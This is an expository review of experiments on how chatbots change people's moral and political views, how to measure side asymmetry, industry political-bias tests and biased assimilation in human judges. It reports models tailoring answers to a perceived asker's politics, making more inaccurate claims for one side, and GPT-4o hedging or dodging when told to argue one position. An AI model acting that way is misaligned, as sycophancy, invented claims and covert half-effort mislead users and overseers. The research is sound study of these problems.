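In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues had 130 people judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then showed them ChatGPT's argument against their verdict. 32% reversed their verdict on the switch version and 37% on the bridge version. The researchers had tentatively predicted fewer reversals on the bridge version, because pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction. People who were less confident or found the judgment harder were more likely to change their verdict, while general trust in AI made no difference. Older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were also more likely to change their verdict in the bridge dilemma.

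Nobody judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument in between, so some of these reversals might have happened anyway. The six-point scale also had no midpoint, so moving from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and, as a control, four with one that kept to non-moral conversation. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Low initial ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. High initial ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks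 later.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the shift. Ratings in the control condition were stable, but their average was already near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not show that people's values changed, because it measured verdicts on the same acts they had discussed.

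### From verdicts to principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a principle. They set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

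In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone brings about a better outcome overall, and in the other ten it doesn't. Somebody who cares only about consequences will reject the harm in the second set and accept it in the first. Let $r_1$ be the share of beneficial harms that a person rejects, and $r_2$ the share of the others. The standard formulas for the person's utilitarian inclination $U$ and deontological inclination $D$ are

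$$U = r_2 - r_1, \qquad D = \frac{r_1}{1 - U}.$$

A person who rejects six of the ten beneficial harms and nine of the ten others has $U = 0.3$ and $D = 0.86$. If the same person later rejects only three of the beneficial harms, $U$ doubles to 0.6 and $D$ falls to 0.75.

Each version of the model strengthened the inclination it argued from. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A score based on 20 dilemmas is a better measure of a person's principles than a single verdict. But people were scored on the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so someone who only remembered the advice on each one would score much like someone whose principles had changed. Testing people on new dilemmas would have distinguished remembered advice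 from changed principles.

In the second experiment, 274 Americans were asked after the dilemmas how far they agreed with 11 proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies included legalising assisted dying, compulsory vaccination and a death penalty policy, and the models had been set up to discuss only the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based version made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies by raising their deontological inclination. The consequence-based version had no such effect on any of them.

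These indirect effects are estimates of how much of the model's influence on votes passed through the inclination score. The researchers randomised which model people talked to but couldn't randomise their inclinations, so anything else that makes a person both reject harm in dilemmas and dislike new policies could produce the same pattern. The votes were also hypothetical.

There is less evidence on everyday moral issues. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (2025), 101 people reported a weaker commitment to eating meat after a conversation with a chatbot than before it. Their beliefs that eating meat is necessary and natural also weakened, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not. These changes in attitudes and beliefs may not affect what people eat.

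### Ratings of models and ethicists

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of humans. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, reports that the humans were undergraduates and attributes the result to GPT-4's style.

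Two studies compared language models' advice with that of a professional ethicist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) found no significant difference in perceived usefulness between his published advice and GPT-4's. Danica Dillion and colleagues later tested GPT-4o in a study published in 2025. Scientific American, covering the preprint, reported that 900 online raters had judged the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's.

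Without an answer key, a rater who calls moral advice correct is mostly reporting agreement with it. If most raters share a moral mistake, advice that repeats the mistake will score well. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both altruistic and selfish advice, and people rated the quality of the altruistic advice 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39. The altruistic advice may have been better, but people who merely preferred its conclusion would have given the same scores.

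Persuasiveness is no better than high ratings as a test of whether moral advice is sound, since ChatGPT's early advice on the footbridge dilemma persuaded people of opposite verdicts. High ratings do show that readers find a model's advice acceptable, which is a good reason to expect people to use it.

### Whether moral views resist argument more than policy views

According to one influential account in psychology, moral judgments come from quick emotional reactions, and people find reasons for them afterwards. If so, arguments should change moral views less than they change policy views.

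The results so far don't show that moral judgments, especially emotional ones, are harder to move than policy views. If selfish and altruistic advice had equally large effects in the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, each moved verdicts by 6 or 7 points, which is at the upper end of what short policy messages achieve. Krügel's team and Tamura's both found that judgments about the bridge version of the trolley problem, the most emotional dilemma, moved at least as readily as judgments about the switch version. However, in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, did not respond to ChatGPT's advice.

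Comparing trolley verdicts with policy views is unfair because few people have ever defended a position on the trolley problem or had anything at stake in it, while many have held a view on immigration or taxes for years. Tamura and colleagues found that unconfident people were the ones who gave way, so trolley verdicts may be easy to change because they are unfamiliar, regardless of their moral content. Some issues, such as assisted dying, are also both moral and political.

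A fair comparison of moral and policy questions would use the same model, message length, response scale and kind of participant for both, with a control group for each. Researchers would match the questions on familiarity and on how confident people felt about them. They could even use a single issue, asking some people whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, and others whether a doctor who does so acts wrongly.

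None of these experiments tests AI arguments on both moral dilemmas and policy questions. Ikeda tested advice on moral and non-moral decisions, but the non-moral ones included choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, which are nothing like policy questions. Lyu and colleagues measured the same people's views on dilemmas and policies, but gave them AI arguments only about the dilemmas.

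## Whether models persuade equally well for either side

A model that argues better for one side than the other could tilt opinion even if people used it equally for both. Most of the policy persuasion experiments described so far can't detect this, because the model argued only one side of each issue. Bai and colleagues tested messages supporting policies. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude argue for liberal positions on tuition and restrooms and for a conservative one on the minimum wage. Claude persuaded people in both political directions, but any difference between the effects could have come from the issue rather than the side.

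### Measuring the difference

Side asymmetry is the difference in how far the same model moves opinion when it argues for one side of an issue rather than the other. Measuring it takes three randomly assigned groups. One group reads the model's case for a higher fuel tax, say, another reads its case against, and a control group reads neither. If their average support for the tax afterwards is $F$, $A$ and $C$, the case for the tax has produced a shift of $F - C$ and the case against it a shift of $C - A$. Then

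$$\text{side asymmetry} = (F - C) - (C - A) = F + A - 2C.$$

A positive number means that the argument for the tax moved people more than the argument against it. Without a control group, researchers would know only $F - A$. If that is 16 points, each argument may have moved people by 8 points, or one may have moved them by 16 and the other not at all. The experiment with ChatGPT's trolley advice has this problem.

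Side asymmetry is also harder to measure precisely than a persuasive effect, because any chance error in the control average counts twice. With $n$ people in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

$$\text{one shift: } \sigma\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad \text{side asymmetry: } \sigma\sqrt{6/n}.$$

Measuring the difference between two arguments' effects as precisely as either effect alone takes three times as many people. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, an asymmetry smaller than about 5 points could easily be chance. Many short messages move opinion by less than that. An experiment large enough to show that both arguments work may therefore be too small to show which works better.

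People's starting positions also complicate the comparison. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the control average is 70, the case for the tax raises it to 76, and the case against lowers it to 60. The raw shifts are 6 and 10 points, so the case against looks stronger. But the average could rise by at most 30 points, while it could fall by as much as 70. As shares of the possible change, the shifts are 6/30, or 20%, and 10/70, or 14%, so the case for the tax looks stronger.

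Neither measure is simply correct. Raw points treat a move from 90 to 92 as a tenth of a move from 0 to 20, while shares of the room treat the two as equal. If the numbers were percentages of people in favour, many researchers would use odds, and the answer would change again, because the case against would have the larger effect. It would divide the odds of support by 1.56 (from 70:30 to 60:40), while the case for would multiply them by 1.36 (from 70:30 to 76:24).

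An asymmetry is more convincing if it favors the same side on every measure, or if the control average is near 50, where both sides have equal room to shift opinion. Researchers can also compare people who started equally far from the position they read about, such as those at 30 who read the case for and those at 70 who read the case against. Even then, one group may hold its opinions more firmly.

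### Experiments with both sides of an issue

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came close to this design in an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed one version of the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough and another that it has gone too far, and they assigned a third no position. The control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

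The "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points towards its position, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards its own. Frantzi and colleagues compared each version with the control group but didn't directly test the 0.58-point gap between the two shifts. The shifts have standard errors of 0.16 and 0.12, so the gap's standard error is at most 0.28, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

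Starting positions probably don't explain the difference either. The two shifts would be proportional to the room left on the scale in each direction only if the average opinion had started at about 7.2, well towards "too far". Frantzi and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of Britons thought women's equality had gone far enough, which suggests a more even division.

GPT-4o also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position. Compared with that version rather than the control group, instructing it to argue "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in that direction, and instructing it to argue "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way. The two instructions therefore had similar effects, and the asymmetry seems to come from GPT-4o's tilt when it had no instruction about what to argue.

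A larger experiment on US policy found a gap in the other political direction. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, some people first had a three-minute text conversation with a model that argued either the conservative or the liberal side. Others talked to a model that presented both sides or to one that was not told to take a side, and the rest answered without a conversation.

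Arguing the conservative side multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16 (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.67), and arguing the liberal side multiplied the odds of a liberal answer by 1.54 (1.22 to 1.92). Steering a model therefore works in both directions, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Different models argued the two sides, so this result also isn't a side asymmetry as defined above. For each topic, Aldahoul and colleagues picked the models whose answers to survey questions were the most conservative or the most liberal. On gun control, for example, the models arguing the conservative side included Grok 4.3 and Phi 4, and those arguing the liberal side included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the conservative side did do better, its models may have been better persuaders. Having every model argue both sides would have shown whether this was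 the reason.

The models that were not told to take a side had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had chosen them for their leanings. The result rules out any effect large enough for the researchers to consider meaningful. A model can therefore lean to one side in surveys without persuading the people who talk to it.

This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's effect on opinions about feminism when it had no assigned position. The feminism conversations were spoken and three times as long, and opinions were measured on an 11-point scale, which can detect smaller changes than a choice between support and opposition. GPT-4o may also have an unusual slant on feminism. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these explains the different results.

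### Where a difference can come from

A model may refuse to argue one side, or hedge when it does. Suppose each argument it writes moves readers by 10 points, but it refuses 30% of requests to argue against the fuel tax. The average shift on that side falls to 7 points, even though the arguments it does write are equally good. In the conversations about feminism, GPT-4o hedged 89% of the time when it argued "too far", compared with 56% to 66% in the other two conditions. It dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 21% to 27% of the others. (Gemini 2.5 Pro did the coding, after the researchers had checked it against their own.)

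A model can also comply fully but write weaker arguments for one side. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. The larger difference was in how often it addressed the reasons that people who disagreed had given for their view. It did so for 83% of them when it argued "not far enough" but only about a quarter when it argued "too far".

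Participants rated the two versions as about equally persuasive, so their ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. The prompt may also have contributed to it. GPT-4o was instructed to maintain its position if tenable, which left it room to concede when it argued the "too far" side.

Another possible source is the accuracy of the claims. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in US, Canadian and Polish elections. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, according to Nature Asia. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe this as an imbalance in what the models "know". There may have been fewer true points to make for those candidates, or the models' training text may have contained more false claims supporting them.

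Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models were equally persuasive whether or not their claims were true, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about false claims. If a model runs out of true points for one side and invents others, the false claims could hide an asymmetry between the sides. Equal persuasive effects therefore don't prove that a model treats both sides equally. Researchers could check by removing the false claims from both arguments and testing the corrected versions on new readers.

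The audience can also create an asymmetry, through its starting positions or its distrust of the speaker. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the belief. If supporters of one party already expect chatbots to be hostile, they may discount even a good argument. Partisans also tend to resist arguments against their own side, whoever makes them. Researchers can separate the effect of the audience from that of the arguments by showing the same texts to people with the opposite starting opinions. If the asymmetry reverses, it probably comes from the audience.

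Finally, one side may have the better case. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far than that it has not gone far enough. If so, a perfectly fair and skilled advocate would also have moved people further towards "not far enough" than towards "too far".

### Comparing the arguments without an audience

Developers test for some of these problems without recruiting readers by asking one model for arguments or answers from different political perspectives and having a second model grade them. Their reasons are political as well as scientific. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

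Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request, such as for a persuasive essay, from opposing political perspectives. A grader checks whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

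Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader, so it graded its own answers among others. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders on a similar task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the prompt asked. GPT-4o was evasive in this way in the conversations about feminism, and a lenient grader could miss it. The score also doesn't show which party a model treats worse. A model that fails on 6% of pairs might treat the same party worse every time or each party worse equally often.

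More recent scores are close to the maximum. In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, found no published count of the prompt pairs and no mention of who graded them. In its own test, which used a grader from another company, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That sample is too small to distinguish a model that is even-handed 99% of the time from one that is even-handed 92% of the time.

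OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how models respond to questions with a political slant. It uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader checks for faults such as refusals and one-sided coverage. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. However, the test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only when the user hasn't asked for it, so it provides little evidence of how well a model argues a side on request.

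The Washington Post also tested how models answer political questions, and the results look much worse. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's high scores, because a model may argue against the death penalty when asked for its view and still write equally good essays for and against it when asked for both.

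How far a model seems to lean also depends on the country and on who is asking. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models and varied only how the person asking described themselves. When the asker gave no description, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when askers said they were conservative Republicans, and rose to between 85% and 93% when they said they were progressive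 Democrats. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Much of that difference may be a ceiling effect. The midpoints of the ranges give a rough comparison. The Republican moved the share from 73.5% to 28.5%, or 61% of the way to zero, and the Democrat moved it from 73.5% to 89%, or 58% of the way to 100%. Törnberg and Schimmel also favour a ceiling explanation, because the models that started furthest left shifted furthest right for the Republican.

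None of these tests measures persuasion. Two essays can look equally thorough to a grader and still change readers' views by different amounts. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive a message seems is rarely related to how persuasive it is. A good next step would be to take pairs of essays that pass Anthropic's test, show each essay to a separate group of people, and compare how much each group's views change.

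### Merit or bias

On factual questions, researchers hope to find a side asymmetry, meaning that a model is more persuasive when it argues for the true answer. If a model moves people 10 points towards the true answer when assigned that side, but only 4 points towards the false answer when assigned the other, the audience is responding to the truth. It would be alarming if a model could argue just as persuasively that a vaccine causes autism as that it doesn't. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate depends on a similar advantage for the truth.

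Now suppose the same model moves people 10 points towards a higher fuel tax and 4 points away from it. Perhaps the case for the tax is better, or perhaps the model is better at making it. Let $D$ be the asymmetry that the experiment measures, $M$ the asymmetry that two equally able and honest advocates would produce with the same audience, and $B$ the part that comes from the model:

$$D = M + B.$$

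The experiment measures only $D$, which here is 6 points. The model may be perfectly fair, with $M = 6$ and $B = 0$, or it may account for the whole difference, with $M = 0$ and $B = 6$. It could also be that $M = -2$ and $B = 8$, in which case the case against the tax would have done better with a fair model. More participants would make the estimate of $D$ more precise but would not show how much of it comes from $M$ and how much from $B$.

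Human writers offer a partial solution. If people write the case for each side and researchers test it on the same audience, the human asymmetry is $D_h = M + B_h$, where $B_h$ is the writers' own bias. Subtracting one from the other removes $M$:

$$D - D_h = B - B_h.$$

Comparing a model with human writers shows whether the model is more lopsided than they are, but not whether either is fair. Models learn from text that people wrote, so the two may well share a bias. Recruiting writers who believe in the side they argue would help, since a writer who dislikes a position may argue it halfheartedly.

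Even a perfect estimate of $M$ would show only which side fair advocates could make more convincing to a particular audience, not which side is right.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left. He says that avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to progressive morality, and that honest models will contradict claims more common on the far right, such as denials of climate change. He thinks calling this lean a bias misunderstands the purpose of the training.

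Some evidence suggests that training after the initial stage produces the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after developers had trained them to follow instructions. The models' answers to policy questions were mostly near the political centre before this training, but all three moved left after it, close to the average strong Democrat. This fits Hagendorff's account, but the training could also have passed on the political preferences of the people who designed it or rated the answers.

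Hagendorff's argument is strongest on factual questions, where evidence can show that a model is right to reject a claim, and weaker on questions of value. Opponents and supporters of abortion, for example, both want to prevent harm but disagree about who is harmed. Hagendorff says that developers don't train models to honour authority, loyalty or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. A model trained only on harm and fairness may well lean left, but that doesn't show that only those values should count.

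Requiring a model to be equally persuasive for both sides isn't neutral, because it makes sense only if both sides deserve an equal hearing, and someone has to decide which questions meet that condition. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but people who disagree about an issue often disagree about whether it is settled.

Developers can still fix some problems without taking a position on which side is right, such as a model ignoring objections or inventing facts when it argues for one side. Adjusting a model until it persuades equally well for both sides is riskier. If one side has the better case, the model would have to argue that side worse than it could or exaggerate the case for the other.

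## How prior attitudes shape the judgment of two-sided arguments

Two friends on opposite sides of a fuel tax watch the same debate about it, and each thinks their own side won easily. At least one of them may have judged unfairly, or both may have weighed every argument in the same way but started with different views. Anyone who uses people as judges in AI debate needs to tell these cases apart. Psychologists were studying the problem long before language models existed, so most of the evidence concerns arguments that people wrote.

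### The death penalty experiment

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its strength. It should produce biased assimilation, in which people rate evidence higher when it agrees with what they already think. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the classic demonstration in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms of them.

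Lord and colleagues asked proponents and opponents of the death penalty to rate the quality of two studies, one with evidence that it deters crime and one with evidence against, on a scale from −8 to 8. Proponents rated the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a difference in quality between the methods can't explain the pattern. When asked how their views had changed, proponents said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. The researchers called this attitude polarisation, meaning that the same mixed evidence drives opposed groups further apart.

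When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the same direction rather than polarising, according to the figures reprinted in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). The pro-deterrence result moved proponents up by 1.3 points and opponents up by 0.4, and the opposite result moved them down by 0.7 and 0.9. Opponents turned against the pro-deterrence study only after reading its details and the criticisms, which gave them something to object to.

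Taber and Lodge brought motivated reasoning into political science in 2006. They described three habits that could protect an opinion: people find arguments they agree with stronger, work harder to rebut ones they disagree with, and seek out material that supports their views. If these habits are strong enough, an argument against someone's view could strengthen that view, an effect researchers call backlash.

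### Adding a comparison group

Lord and colleagues gave all 48 students the same mixed evidence, so the study had no control group. They also relied on the students' own reports of how much their views had changed. A student asked how far a study shifted her view may instead report how strongly she holds it.

Guess and Coppock (2018) fixed both problems. They updated the original materials and gave each participant two randomly chosen reports. Each report could favour deterrence, oppose it or be inconclusive, so the two could agree or differ. The experiment had 686 participants, according to their later *Errata*.

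The 118 people who read one report on each side reproduced the 1979 results. Proponents said they had moved 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against. However, the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed that reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both proponents and opponents. It also raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among proponents and 0.23 among opponents.

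The two groups responded equally on the factual question but differed on the policy. Motivated reasoning could explain the difference, but there are more ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks execution is wrong in itself can accept that it deters murder and still oppose it. Opponents also started near the bottom of the scale, so evidence against the death penalty could hardly lower their support further.

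Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments, one with videos about the minimum wage and one with invented research on gun control. Across all three, they estimated 24 effects on supporters, opponents and people in between, and 23 went in the direction of the evidence. The gun control evidence had little effect overall. Its clearest effect was on supporters of stricter laws. After reading evidence against those laws, they became 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to support them, the opposite of what backlash theories predict.

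Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved the other way. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence happens but is infrequent. How researchers measure change also matters. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change, but Guess and Coppock report in their appendix that no replication comparing attitudes before and after has found it.

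In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) generalizes these results. He claims that when people receive facts or arguments, opposed groups move in the same direction by similar amounts but still disagree. He accepts that the strong form of this claim, that the effect is identical for everyone, is false. The weak form is that backlash doesn't occur, and none of the many experiments in his book showed any.

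His own first example shows that "similar" effects can differ by a factor of about two. Americans in an online sample read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points towards the tax and Democrats 0.54 points. The standard errors were 0.20 and 0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

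Coppock's claim covers only facts and arguments, not group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. Real messages often contain both arguments and group cues, as Paul's article did by identifying him as a Republican. The distinction matters for AI arguments if people come to see a model as belonging to one political side.

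### How fair readers can keep disagreeing

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person should learn from evidence, explains why parallel movement and lasting disagreement go together. Let $H$ be a factual claim, such as that a fuel tax would cut traffic, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

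The last fraction is the reader's odds on the claim before seeing the evidence. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A sceptic who gave the claim a 20% chance had odds of 1 to 4, which triple to 3 to 4, or 43%. A believer who gave it 80% had odds of 4 to 1, which triple to 12 to 1, or 92%. The sceptic's probability rose by 23 percentage points and the believer's by only 12, but both multiplied their odds by three. On the log-odds scale, each moved by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the distance between them stayed the same.

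The other side then presents evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Both readers divide their odds by three and return to 20% and 80%. The evenly matched debate leaves them as far apart as before, even though both were open to persuasion and gave every argument the same weight.

Even when one side of the debate is stronger, judges' verdicts may not change. After the first piece of evidence, the sceptic at 43% still thinks the claim is probably false, and the believer still thinks it is probably true. If 50 judges started at 20% and 50 at 80%, the vote would be split 50–50 before and after, although every judge had moved towards the truth. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take the sceptics to 69% and make the vote unanimous. A win rate based on one verdict per judge would therefore show no effect from the first piece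 of evidence and a large effect from the second.

The two readers move apart only if they weigh the evidence differently. If the sceptic thinks the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is *false*, reading it lowers the sceptic's belief from 20% to about 8%, while the believer's rises to 92%. This can be rational. If a lobby group with every reason to find good evidence produces only a feeble study, a reader could fairly conclude that there is no good evidence to find. Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian learning allows even backlash if people have unusual enough views about what the evidence means.

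### Why unequal ratings don't prove bias

Rating one study above another because of its conclusion can be reasonable, even if it seems unfair. What people already know is evidence about whether a surprising result is sound, just as a trusted thermometer's reading is a reason to suspect a new thermometer that disagrees with it.

To see how far this goes, suppose that half of all studies are sound and half are worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one is no better than a coin toss. The believer, at 80%, reads a study that says the claim is false. The chance of that result is

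$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

from a sound study and 0.5 from a worthless one. The believer should therefore give the study only a 34% chance of being sound (0.26/0.76). The sceptic, reading the same study, should give it a 60% chance.

Even a believer who thinks the study is probably worthless should still become less confident in the claim. Averaged over the possibilities that the study is sound or worthless, its result has a 30% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false. The believer's odds should therefore fall from 4 to 1 to 12 to 7, which lowers the probability of the claim from 80% to 63%.

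A matching study on the other side returns the believer to exactly 80%. The believer should now give the congenial study a 55% chance of being sound and the uncongenial one 26%. An unbiased reader can therefore produce the pattern of ratings seen in the death penalty experiment without becoming more polarised.

After marking down the study that opposes the claim, the believer would be making a mistake to decide that the evidence as a whole supports the claim and raise their confidence to 90%. That would count the original opinion twice, once in rating the studies and again in adding them up. A test for bias therefore has to measure how people's views change after they see balanced evidence, because their ratings of the studies and their remaining disagreement are not enough to show bias.

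This calculation works only for factual claims. A person who cares most about rural drivers will find arguments about the tax's cost to those drivers stronger, and no likelihood ratio determines how strong those arguments should seem. On questions of value, it is much harder to distinguish a biased judge from one who applies values that others don't share.

### Ratings of everyday arguments

People tend to rate arguments higher when they agree with the conclusion. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people whether they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate an argument about each. The good arguments gave solid evidence, while the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or reliance on a famous person's endorsement. Participants could tell good arguments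 from bad, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings more. Its effect was around 2.5 times as large as that of argument quality, according to a follow-up by Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*.

That ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments were, and quality would surely have mattered more if they had been gibberish. A better test of bias used self-contradictory arguments. For each topic, the researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument from nearly the same sentences, changing only their order and the conclusion. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that participants preferred the version that matched their own leaning. Both versions contained the same evidence, so a reader judging how well it supported the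 conclusion had little reason to prefer either. Some participants may instead have been rating whether they thought the conclusion was true.

The same thing happens outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) had 840 UK adults rate the same arguments about immigration. People who felt favourably towards immigrants found the pro-immigrant arguments stronger, and the others found the anti-immigrant arguments stronger.

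These ratings don't show whether an argument changed the rater's mind. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured both ratings and changes of opinion. They asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, including animal testing and school uniforms, and then gave them six arguments on each of three issues. One issue got only arguments in favour, another only arguments against, and the third got three of each. The students gave higher ratings to arguments that supported their own opinions, and those with the most extreme opinions showed the most bias. Yet their opinions moved towards whichever side they had read. The more highly students rated an argument, the further they moved towards its conclusion, whether or not they had agreed with it at the start.

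Some of this bias may come from what people believe rather than what they want. The two are hard to separate, because people who want a claim to be true usually also believe it. *Reasoning about climate change* compared people's quick judgments of arguments with judgments they had time to think about, and found no evidence that only motivated reasoning could explain. For arguments against climate action or climate science, the results were consistent with people judging arguments by how well they fit their existing beliefs. But thinking time had no detectable effect on judgments of arguments on the other side.

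Researchers could separate the effects of belief and desire on how people rate arguments by choosing people who believe something they wish were false. For example, a tenant might expect rents to rise but want them to stay flat. The tenant should favour the argument that rents will stay flat if people rate arguments by what they want, and the argument that rents will rise if they rate them by what they believe.

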